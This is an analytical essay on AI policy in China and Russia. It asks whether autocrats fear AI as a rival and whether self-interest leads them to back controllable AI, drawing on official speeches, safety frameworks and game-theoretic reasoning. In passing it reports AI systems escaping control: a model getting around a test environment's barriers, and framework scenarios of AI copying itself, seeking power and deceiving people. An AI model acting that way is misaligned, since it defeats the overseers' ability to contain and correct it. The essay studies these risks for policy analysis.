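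Xi had reasons to talk about safety in Shanghai that were unrelated to his own survival. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consulting firm, argues in the same forum that Chinese leaders treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant problem while China's models lagged behind. Now that those models are close to the best, Lu argues, showing concern about safety helps China's claim to lead internationally. This may well explain why the warning was so prominent. It explains the January session less well, because Xi was then talking to the Politburo, though he knew that Xinhua would publish a summary.

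The speech may still change what regulators test. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. A model's capabilities matter more in a struggle for power than its answers about socialism.

If Xi thought very capable AI was likely to usurp him, he would presumably not want Chinese companies to build it. Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, argued after the April 2025 session that policymakers tacitly supported AGI as long as it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* goes further, citing AGI programs in Beijing and Shanghai and an August 2025 national plan for spreading AI through the economy. Some of this is inference, since Xi did not use the term "AGI" in the 2018 speech the article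 treats as a blueprint. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded from the 2025 session that China meant to compete by applying AI rather than racing to AGI. None of these accounts describes leaders trying to stop AGI because they fear it, as Max Tegmark predicted they would.

### The meanings of "controllable"

"Controllable" (*kekong*) has appeared in Chinese AI policy for years, and it does not always refer to stopping a machine. Arcesati points out that it may mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Control in these senses fails if a chatbot contradicts the party, an intruder takes over the system, or an American supplier stops selling chips. She treats Xi's warning about systems going out of control as a newer concern.

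A system can be controllable in one sense but not another. A chatbot that passes every political test may run on American chips, and one built entirely from Chinese parts may still be easy to hack or behave in ways its developers did not expect.

Xi used "controllable" in different senses at a session in April 2025. He wanted AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" and its base of chips and software to be "independent and controllable". In the second phrase, "independent" means free of foreign dependence or interference, according to DigiChina's editors. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute reads that phrase as a direct reply to American restrictions on chips. The Jamestown Foundation takes "safe, reliable, and controllable" to mean that the party's internal security priorities will shape the most advanced models.

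Coup-proofing depends on who inside the country can give the system orders. An AI system could praise the party, resist hackers and run on Chinese chips, and still obey a disloyal minister. Political control could in principle cover this danger, but the published chatbot rules apply it to model output. The word "controllable" in a Chinese document therefore does not necessarily reflect worry about a coup or about AI disobeying its operators.

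### Chen Yixin's six dangers

The fullest official account of what China fears from AI is an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs the country's main civilian intelligence agency. A magazine of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, published it on September 13, 2026, and the Chinese news outlet Caixin (2026) republished it that evening.

Chen starts with Xi's instructions and treats AI as an opportunity. In the English version from Cowhig's *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen calls AI a strategic industry, with innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline. He then turns to six dangers, summarized below in the order of the Chinese text reproduced on a Chinese financial site (2026).

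| Danger | What Chen describes | Where the threat comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts that spread rumors and stir up hostility | "Hostile forces" and people with "ulterior motives" |
| Cyberattacks | AI that finds software flaws in bulk and carries out complex attacks | Some countries and organizations |
| Spying and leaks | AI-assisted collection of secrets, and sensitive data sent abroad | Foreign spies, careless Chinese users and insecure AI agents |
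| Technological dependence | Export restrictions, monopolized standards and closed systems | Foreign governments with an advantage in AI |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible | The systems, the people who use data badly, and outdated laws |
| Warfare | Algorithms that improve intelligence, targeting and decisions | Any army with better AI |

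In Chen's account, foreigners are behind most of these dangers. He names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as marking a new stage in cyberattacks. He accuses unnamed countries of using "national security" as an excuse to keep technology from others. His example of AI in war is Iran's conflict with the United States and Israel.

Some Chinese citizens appear as careless users who send data abroad by using foreign AI products for sensitive work. Others may be among the people with "ulterior motives", since the phrase does not specify a nationality. Chinese officials also use "hostile forces" for both domestic and foreign opponents. The "public-opinion warfare" Chen warns of could therefore come from an American intelligence agency, a dissident in Shanghai or both, and this vagueness is useful to a ministry that wants to treat critics as foreign agents.

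He writes that by June 2026 more than 500 million people in China were using AI products, and AI services were processing over 140 trillion tokens, or small pieces of text, a day. That is about 280,000 tokens per user, far more than most people could read in a day, so much of it must come from businesses and automated programs. Censors could not check that much text by hand, which helps explain why regulators want to test models before release.

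Chen treats AI systems themselves as a source of trouble mainly in his passage on social governance, where he worries that algorithms may amplify prejudice and that nobody will know whom to blame for an automated decision. He also warns that outsiders could take over users' devices through open-source AI agents, known in China as "lobsters", which became popular in early 2026. A spy hijacking an agent would be a serious problem, but none of these concerns involves an AI system deciding to rebel.

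Chen's six dangers do not include an AI system escaping human control, which Xi had warned about two months earlier. Catherine Thorbecke points out in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Chen does not mention human extinction either. According to Bloomberg's report, published in Business Standard as *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), he sees the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and rivalry between states. Halter (2026) similarly argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* that the party fears above all losing control of the political process.

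Chinese AI companies are also missing from the list of threats, and Chen blames monopoly on foreign countries. The party has previously described private wealth as a political problem. In December 2020, soon after regulators stopped Ant Group's listing, the Politburo called for preventing the "disorderly expansion of capital". In January 2022, the party's disciplinary body promised to cut the links between power and capital. An official who thought of AI founders in the same way could easily have used that language again.

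According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), the minister wants closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a platform for monitoring AI risks, more research on chips and software, and new laws. These measures would let officials see more of what AI companies are doing without splitting the companies up or weakening their founders.

This is less informative than it looks because Chen's ministry hunts foreign spies, and finding them behind a new technology also helps him justify his budget. He had similar concerns before chatbots became so widespread. In an earlier essay, *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, he counted Hong Kong's 2020 security law among the achievements of Xi's security outlook and called for greater technological self-reliance and better protection against sanctions. The minister of public security,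 who deals with protests, might have listed different concerns.

One of his warnings does match what the government did next. He complained about users sending data to foreign AI products shortly before the reported inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot, so other officials evidently took the problem seriously.

### Russia's worry about foreign models

Vladimir Putin told Russian students in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and that a monopoly would be undesirable. He approved Russia's national AI strategy by decree in October 2019 and a substantial revision in February 2024.

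Russia's 2019 AI strategy makes technological sovereignty a basic principle, defined as the necessary degree of Russian independence in AI, achieved partly by giving preference to Russian technology. This is close to the Chinese phrase "independent and controllable". The strategy also briefly discusses "strong" AI, which could think and adapt to new tasks as a person does. It says that creating strong AI might have negative consequences, but it attributes these to the social and technological changes that accompany AI and does not suggest that the system might act against the state.

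By 2024 the Russian government had more practical worries, and its revised strategy deals at length with shortages of computing power and skilled staff and with restrictions imposed by "unfriendly" countries. It aims to raise the computing power available for AI from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to at least 1 exaflop in 2030 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). It also introduced "trusted" AI technologies, which must not harm people, violate their basic rights or damage the interests of society and the state. The last condition could justify nearly any political restriction, but the definition includes little about how anyone would check whether a technology meets it.

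Putin has been blunter in his speeches. At a conference in Moscow in November 2023, he complained that Western search engines and generative models were selective and biased, and sometimes ignored or "canceled" Russian culture. He said foreign systems must not be allowed a monopoly in Russia, reasoning that a model trained mostly on Western material absorbs Western values and passes them on to its users.

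Putin returned to this subject in November 2025. He argued that generative models had become an important way of spreading information and could therefore shape people's values and worldview. He said Russia could not accept critical dependence on foreign systems, calling this a matter of state, technological and "value" sovereignty. He also ordered the creation of a national headquarters to direct work on AI.

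Russia's National Security Strategy of July 2021, which the Security Council helps to prepare, had already made a related complaint about foreign companies. It accuses transnational corporations of trying to monopolize the internet and control all the information on it, and says they censor content and block alternative platforms. The strategy does treat technology companies as holders of political power, but the companies are foreign and the power it describes is influence over what Russians read.

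Russian-made models can also cause offense. In 2023 Sergei Mironov, who leads a parliamentary party that usually supports the Kremlin, asked prosecutors to examine Kandinsky, Sberbank's image generator, because he thought its pictures gave a negative impression of Russia. Sberbank is state-controlled, so Mironov was very unlikely to be suggesting that its owner was plotting. A model can embarrass even a trusted company because its output reflects its training data.

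The closest Russian equivalent to Xi's language about loss of control is in a code of ethics that Sberbank, Yandex and other companies signed in October 2021. Under the code, developers should share information about possible ways of creating strong AI and prevent the threats it may pose, and the state should control its use. This is a fairly plain statement of ruler control, but the code is voluntary and companies face no legal penalty for breaking it.

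### Whether either government describes a usurper

Putin and Chen both fear that foreigners will use AI to change what people at home believe, and both want to depend less on foreign technology. Chen worries more about what people do with AI, because China already has some of the world's best models and hundreds of millions of users. Russia is well behind, so Putin worries more that Russians will have to use foreign models.

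China tests what chatbots say before the public can use them. At the end of 2025, Russia had no general test of this kind and relied more on people friendly to the government controlling the main developers.

Chinese diplomacy also treats AI as a means of subversion. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes countries using an advantage in AI to manipulate opinion abroad and interfere in other states' social systems. This focus on foreign countries suggests that the government worries more about who controls AI than about AI itself acting against the state.

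One Chinese text, the AI Safety Governance Framework, warns that future AI systems might acquire resources on their own, copy themselves, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. The cybersecurity standards committee published it in September 2024, and a second version a year later made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The committee is an official body, so this idea is clearly acceptable in China. But the framework puts the danger near the end of a long list of risks and describes it as a threat to humanity as a whole. It does not discuss what such a system could do to the Communist Party, or what a company or general in command of one could do.

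The leaders could be hiding a fear of being replaced. An official who wrote that AI might overthrow the party would be admitting that the party could fall, and might encourage someone to try to bring it down. Naming a particular company as a threat would also frighten investors the government wants to keep. Blaming foreigners is easier, and Putin's complaints about biased Western models help Sberbank and Yandex sell their own.

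However, the Chinese leadership often talks about the loyalty of its army. It repeats Mao's rule that the party commands the gun, condemns proposals to turn the army into a national force outside party control, and publicly accused two top generals of disloyalty in September 2026. It also has a slogan for the internet, "the party manages the internet", which came first in a list of ten principles that Xi set out in 2023. Leaders who speak so openly about soldiers would probably have found some way to warn officials about AI companies if they saw a similar danger there. Their silence is some evidence that they don't, at least for now. The evidence is limited because the party has worried about its generals for almost a century and about capable AI for only a few years.

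Putin has talked about the dangers of AI more casually. In a February 2024 interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson, he said that nobody could stop AI research, and that countries would agree on limits once they felt that its uncontrolled development threatened humanity. Two months earlier, at his annual televised question session, a student had appeared on screen as an AI-generated copy of Putin and asked whether he had many doubles. Putin answered that only one person should look like him and speak with his voice, and that it would be him. He treated the copy as a joke and called the student his first double, though a copy good enough to give orders in his voice would be very useful to anyone planning a coup.

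## Whether survival interest makes autocrats support controllable AI

Even a ruler who doesn't see AI as a rival may want firm controls on it, because a system that nobody could stop would end his power along with everyone else's. Some people who worry about loss of control therefore hope that autocrats will back safety measures out of self-interest. How much support they can expect depends on which kind of control a ruler wants.

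### Ruler control and human control

After Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control, Channing Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) asked whose control he meant. The question is fair, though Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group that wants the United States to stay ahead of China.

Ruler control (the ruler's ability to direct and stop a system) and human control (the ability of people in general to stop it) overlap for some systems but not others.

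| AI system | Ruler control | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that has copied itself onto computers nobody can trace | No | No |
| A robot army that obeys only the ruler | Yes | Only through the ruler |
| A model that independent auditors can halt | Partial, because the auditors can overrule the ruler | Yes |
| A model whose weights anyone can download | Only over copies the police can reach | Each user can stop one copy, but nobody can stop them all |

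A dictator and his citizens both gain from research on preventing AI systems that nobody can stop. Their interests diverge over an AI army that obeys only the ruler, because he can stop it but the people it attacks cannot. They also diverge over auditors who can switch off the ruler's AI soldiers during an uprising. Such auditors can block his orders, which makes them a rival center of power.

A ruler who spends heavily on control may not spend the money on making the AI itself reliable, which is the problem that worries AI researchers. In the earlier comparison of machine guards with human ones, he gained more from safer operators than from a more reliable machine. He would therefore start by vetting engineers, which does little for anyone else. He would work on the machine first only if he thought it more dangerous than the people running it.

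### The argument from self-interest

Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, points out that China and the United States set safety standards for drugs and airplanes for their own benefit, and argues that they could logically do the same for AI. Companies could then sell "tool AI" (AI that people can control). They could not deploy AGI, or even develop potentially uncontrollable versions, until they had quantified the risk, as builders of nuclear reactors must for a meltdown. Once both countries had these standards, they would have reason to harmonize them and press other countries to follow.

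Tegmark's argument is about countries. It applies to an autocrat only if the ruler wants to stay in power, AI outside anyone's control threatens his hold on power, he will therefore make sacrifices to control it, and he will accept limits on his own country to get limits on others.

Rulers surely want to stay in power, but they may not look far ahead. A ruler with a 5 percent chance of falling each year, for ordinary reasons, has about a 60 percent chance of still being in office in ten years (0.95^10). If the yearly risk is 15 percent, that chance drops to about 20 percent. If loss of control of AI is a decade away, the less secure ruler has only a third as much personal reason to prevent it. A ruling party can expect to outlast its leader, so the motive should be stronger where a party, rather than one man, makes the decisions.

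### Whether Chinese leaders believe in the danger

The Chinese statements collected in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) are evidence that autocrats support controllable AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, which wants governments to agree to halt the development of superintelligence, compiled them to show that China wants to cooperate.

Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition among countries would produce a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. Andrew Yao, a scientist who helps lead China's AI safety institute, has said that sufficiently intelligent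 models will deceive people. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants.

MIRI picked these statements because they were encouraging. Yi Zeng appears in four of the twelve entries, and most of the officials were addressing foreigners. The statements describe a danger to humanity, and none mentions the party's hold on power as a reason to act. The collection is decent evidence that senior Chinese officials know about loss of control and are willing to talk about it, but much weaker evidence of what they would give up to prevent it.

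At least one person with access to the top leaders worries about losing control of AI. Zheng Nanning, the specialist who lectured the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned a few months later that AI could escape control by repeatedly improving itself, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, an AI safety organization in Beijing. Outsiders don't know whether he told the Politburo the same thing.

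Most Chinese policymakers seem less worried. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that they largely see AI as powerful but governable. An official who thinks this way can sincerely warn about loss of control while expecting competent regulators to prevent it, and so will see no need to stop building AI.

### Preparations for loss of control

China's official AI safety framework has included a scenario of power-seeking AI since 2024. The 2025 version added that this scenario could start with a sudden "leap" in a system's intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). An expert commentary on the internet regulator's website then discussed an AI "breaking loose" and threatening human survival. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle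 Emerging AI Risks* describes more than 30 practical measures in the 2025 version for developers, operators and users, such as the ability to restore an earlier version of a model. The government issued a third version on September 14, 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

The framework is not binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, thought the 2025 version might preview technical standards and possibly regulations, and some more specific work has followed. In February 2026, a state-backed institute added deception and loss of control to its benchmark for testing models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. China's cybersecurity standards committee also published a 90-page report on AI agents. Most of the 11 threats it identifies are everyday ones such as data leaks, but its remedies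 include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the guidelines, developers have to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

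Chinese regulators have a practical reason to care about keeping AI under control. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists this among several such incidents that summer, most of which involved American models. Concordia AI, which does its own monitoring of frontier models, reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety was stagnating, according to a headline in its *AI Safety in China*.

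Chinese law makes more modest demands of developers. In The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment compares it with California's law, which requires companies to plan for the possibility of a system exceeding human control. China's rules focus on controlling information and protecting data. Lee likewise thinks a Chinese developer worries less about future capabilities than about breaking rules on politically sensitive content, which could put it out of business.

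That could change soon. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reporting, describes plans for broad safety standards but gives no date for them to take effect.

### Whether rulers will pay for control

China's leaders have accepted economic harm for the sake of control before. The Diplomat's *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI* (2024) connects the campaign against Jack Ma and other technology companies with a collapse in new startups, from more than 51,000 in 2018 to a projected 260 in 2024. Yuan-denominated venture funds raised $125 billion in 2017 and only $5.38 billion in 2024. The startup figures look too extreme to take literally, and a weak economy explains some of the fall in funding, but the party evidently tolerated considerable damage to private business.

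That money bought control over companies, though, and the party has been much less willing to slow AI itself. China's "AI+" plan sets targets of more than 70 percent adoption of agents and new smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, whereas a government that feared losing control of AI agents would presumably want to introduce them gradually.

Lee describes the Chinese debate as one between control and speed. The security ministry and the internet regulator want to keep control of information and data, while the planning and industry ministries want AI used everywhere. China also has researchers who study dangerous capabilities, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has drawn up "yellow lines" and "red lines" for those capabilities, but the researchers appear to have far less influence than either camp.

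Open release is even harder to reconcile with the ability to shut a model down. On July 16, 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which within a day topped a widely watched coding leaderboard, ahead of Anthropic's best model. The next day Xi urged his audience in Shanghai to "encourage open-source", and in the same speech he warned about loss of control, as The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) points out. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how companies should release such models, warns that nobody can contain a model once its weights are public, because others can retrain it to get around its safeguards.

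The government allowed the release of Kimi K3 and other leading models, so Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* concludes that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. Open models put Chinese technology into products worldwide and may make their users friendlier to China. Concordia AI judged that export controls announced later in 2026 were "not the end of open weight".

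Publishing a model's weights threatens a ruler's hold on power less than it threatens human control of AI. Once the weights are public, the founder of the company that made the model can't cut off ministries that depend on it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each, its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. A dissident group in China could download them, but running the model would take a lot of expensive hardware, which the police could probably find. Foreigners could use copies outside the party's reach to attack Chinese networks, but they couldn't easily use them to overthrow anyone in Beijing. The party's tolerance of open models therefore makes more sense if its leaders are mainly concerned with their own survival than if they are trying to keep AI under human control.

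### Limits that bind both sides

The earlier example of two competing countries gave a ruler a 10 percent chance of losing power if he built advanced AI, 15 percent if he alone held back, and 2 percent if his foreign rival held back too. Suppose the two sign an agreement to stop, but the rival might cheat. If the chance of cheating is c, the ruler's risk under the agreement is

2(1 − c) + 15c percent

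If the ruler signs, his risk is below 10 percent as long as c, the probability that the rival cheats, is under about 0.62. He should therefore sign even if he thinks the rival is slightly more likely to cheat than not. He has no reason to cheat either, because building the system would raise his risk from 2 to 10 percent.

All this depends on the assumed 10 percent risk. If the autocrat thinks his own system carries only a 1 percent risk, he does better by building it whatever the rival does, and he will expect a rival with the same opinion to cheat. So the willingness to accept mutual limits depends mostly on whether both governments think their own AI endangers them. Inspections matter most when they don't think so, which is also when neither will want to sign an agreement. An older commentary in the South China Morning Post, *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, argued that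 Beijing would have to compete even at the risk of unleashing a power it could not control.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a worldwide slowing of frontier AI development that would "require cooperation with China". China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" on September 14, the day the government issued the new version of its own safety framework. State media called the idea a "Cold War playbook". Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia says in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause that American companies design.

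This damages the survival argument less than it seems to. According to Lim's *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (2026), Amodei had also described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. Chinese officials were unlikely to welcome a limit on the pace of AI development from someone who wanted the democracies to win. Lim thinks Beijing wants an equal say when countries set the standards. Butts reported that Elon Musk left his meetings in 2023 believing that Beijing was "definitely interested in working in a cooperative international framework".

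The two governments did agree on less demanding measures during Xi's visit to Washington later that month. They set up a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the American side called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Xinhua wrote only of artificial intelligence. Neither side agreed to slow AI down. Before the talks, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same.

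Chinese and American experts have gone further than their governments. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, count 14 rounds of talks since 2019 between Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington. The participants don't represent their governments, and they have made slow progress, producing three reports on terminology alone. Xiao writes that expert talks between the two countries have covered loss of control, and that many people on both sides have similar worries.

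In April 2026 three American specialists visited Shanghai and Beijing to talk about loss of control over AI. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe proposing, among other things, that governments watch for early signs of it much as intelligence agencies watch for signs of an attack. They came home convinced that the two countries had a basis for serious talks, but they had gone there to make that case, and they report no commitment from anyone on the Chinese side. If Chinese leaders did become frightened, these contacts mean they would have people at hand who knew what to propose.

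### Why a frightened ruler might still resist limits

Independent testing requires openness, but autocrats prefer secrecy. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for dangerous capabilities but does not publish the results. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials say safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That claim gives Chinese officials a good reason to say very little in those talks.

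A ruler can have his AI tested in secret. He could have two teams check each other's work, as Lavrenti Beria's hydrogen bomb designers did, as long as the teams were not too afraid to report bad news. These tests might satisfy him, but foreign governments could not rely on tests they never saw, and his own citizens would not learn what the system could do to them. Secrecy is therefore a bigger obstacle to treaties than to safety at home.

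A ruler who is close to losing power, however, can't wait for safer machines. If he expects a 40 percent chance of falling this year, he should accept an obedient AI army that cuts this to 25 percent, even if most of the remaining danger comes from the army itself. He would still want it to be controllable and might fund quick tests, but he would not delay it for two years to get better ones. Fear for his survival would therefore make a desperate ruler more reckless, though it would make a secure one more careful. China's leaders are not desperate, yet Lee finds little sign in the Chinese army's published doctrine that anyone there is pressing for restraint.

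Fear might also lead a ruler to take over a lab instead of slowing it down. Ant Group is the usual precedent, since Chinese regulators cut Jack Ma's power without trying to eliminate mobile payments. If the Communist Party came to see an AI developer as a rival, it could likewise replace the founder and keep the engineers at work. A takeover could even speed up the work, as happened with the Soviet bomb project after Stalin gave it to his police chief. A state lab would be easier to stop later, because it has no private investors pressing it to continue and a single order could close it. But the ruler might not want to stop it, since by then he would own the most powerful AI in the country.

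Interest in controlling AI may also have little to do with autocracy. Twenty-eight countries, most of them democracies, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023. California's legislature has required companies to plan for loss of control, a risk that China's rules do not stress. The Trump administration has rejected calls to slow AI development, but it has set up a nominally voluntary review of new models before release.

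An autocrat has more at stake personally than an elected president, because a fallen dictator may go to prison or die. If that difference mattered much, China should by now be more cautious about AI than the United States. Instead, the two governments behave in nearly the same way, talking about the risks and setting up a hotline while they keep building. Competition between them seems to explain this better than fear of losing power at home.

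### What self-interest predicts for each measure

A ruler who cares only about survival should like some safety measures much more than others, depending on who gets the power to stop the system and who learns its secrets.

| Measure | What survival interest predicts | What China had done by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown powers | Strong support, with the switch in the ruler's hands | Told developers to be able to block agents; let companies publish models nobody can recall |
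| Incident reporting | Full reports to the ruler, few to anyone else | Set four levels of severity at home; agreed to a channel with the United States |
| Outside audits | Only by people who depend on the ruler | Allowed third-party tests; proposed no independent monitors inside companies |
| Limits on training | Only if foreign rivals accept them too | Rejected the American proposal |
| Verified treaties | Interest in principle, resistance to inspectors | Agreed to principles without inspection |

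Shutdown powers should be the easiest controls for an autocrat to accept, because they serve both the ruler and the public until the two disagree about when to use them. The May 2026 guidelines are consistent with this, although they put the first responsibility on developers and users. A ruler worried about coups would want the state to have its own off switch, in case a developer refused to shut a system down.

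Incident reporting helps a ruler as informers do. China's emergency-response standard for AI covers harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks but does not explicitly address frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Its examples of the most serious level include large-scale misinformation. Officials evidently had political security in mind before runaway AI when they wrote the standard.

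Xiao points out that a government may mistake another country's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. A ruler can lose power in a war he did not mean to start, so he has a selfish reason to want the channel with the United States, which would let him explain an accident. The channel may look like a concession because it could reveal embarrassing failures, but he can decide case by case what to disclose.

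China allows developers to hire third parties to audit their models, and its standards also envisage outside researchers testing open models. It has not proposed anything like the independent monitors that Anthropic wants inside AI companies. Party cells and golden shares already put observers inside many firms, but those observers report to the party. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report, written for a forum run by China's internet regulator, that called for international safety evaluations to be centered on the United Nations instead of the small group of countries that now conducts them. This would give China more say over the testers, which may be part of the proposal's appeal.

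China's refusal of limits on training fits the prediction but doesn't confirm it. A government that saw no danger would also have refused, and so would one that distrusted Amodei. A limit on China's own labs that no foreigner had asked for would be more revealing, such as a rule that companies need state approval before using the most capable models internally. A party that feared a rival power center would have reason to impose such a limit even while racing the United States, since it could exempt the labs it trusted. China's main chatbot rules don't cover internal use.

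The closest thing to a **verified treaty** is the agreement Xi and President Biden reached in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. It has no inspections, and neither leader gave anything up, because no ruler wants a machine to decide on nuclear war for him. Sun Chenghao, one of Xiao's colleagues at Tsinghua, thinks that the two countries can't expect much transparency about nuclear weapons soon, and that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic.

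A treaty limiting AI training would be harder for an autocrat to accept, because inspectors would want to enter data centers that might also run police and military systems. Inspectors could perhaps count the chips and measure the electricity without looking at the models. That would protect most of the autocrat's secrets, but foreigners would still learn how much computing power he had and where it was.
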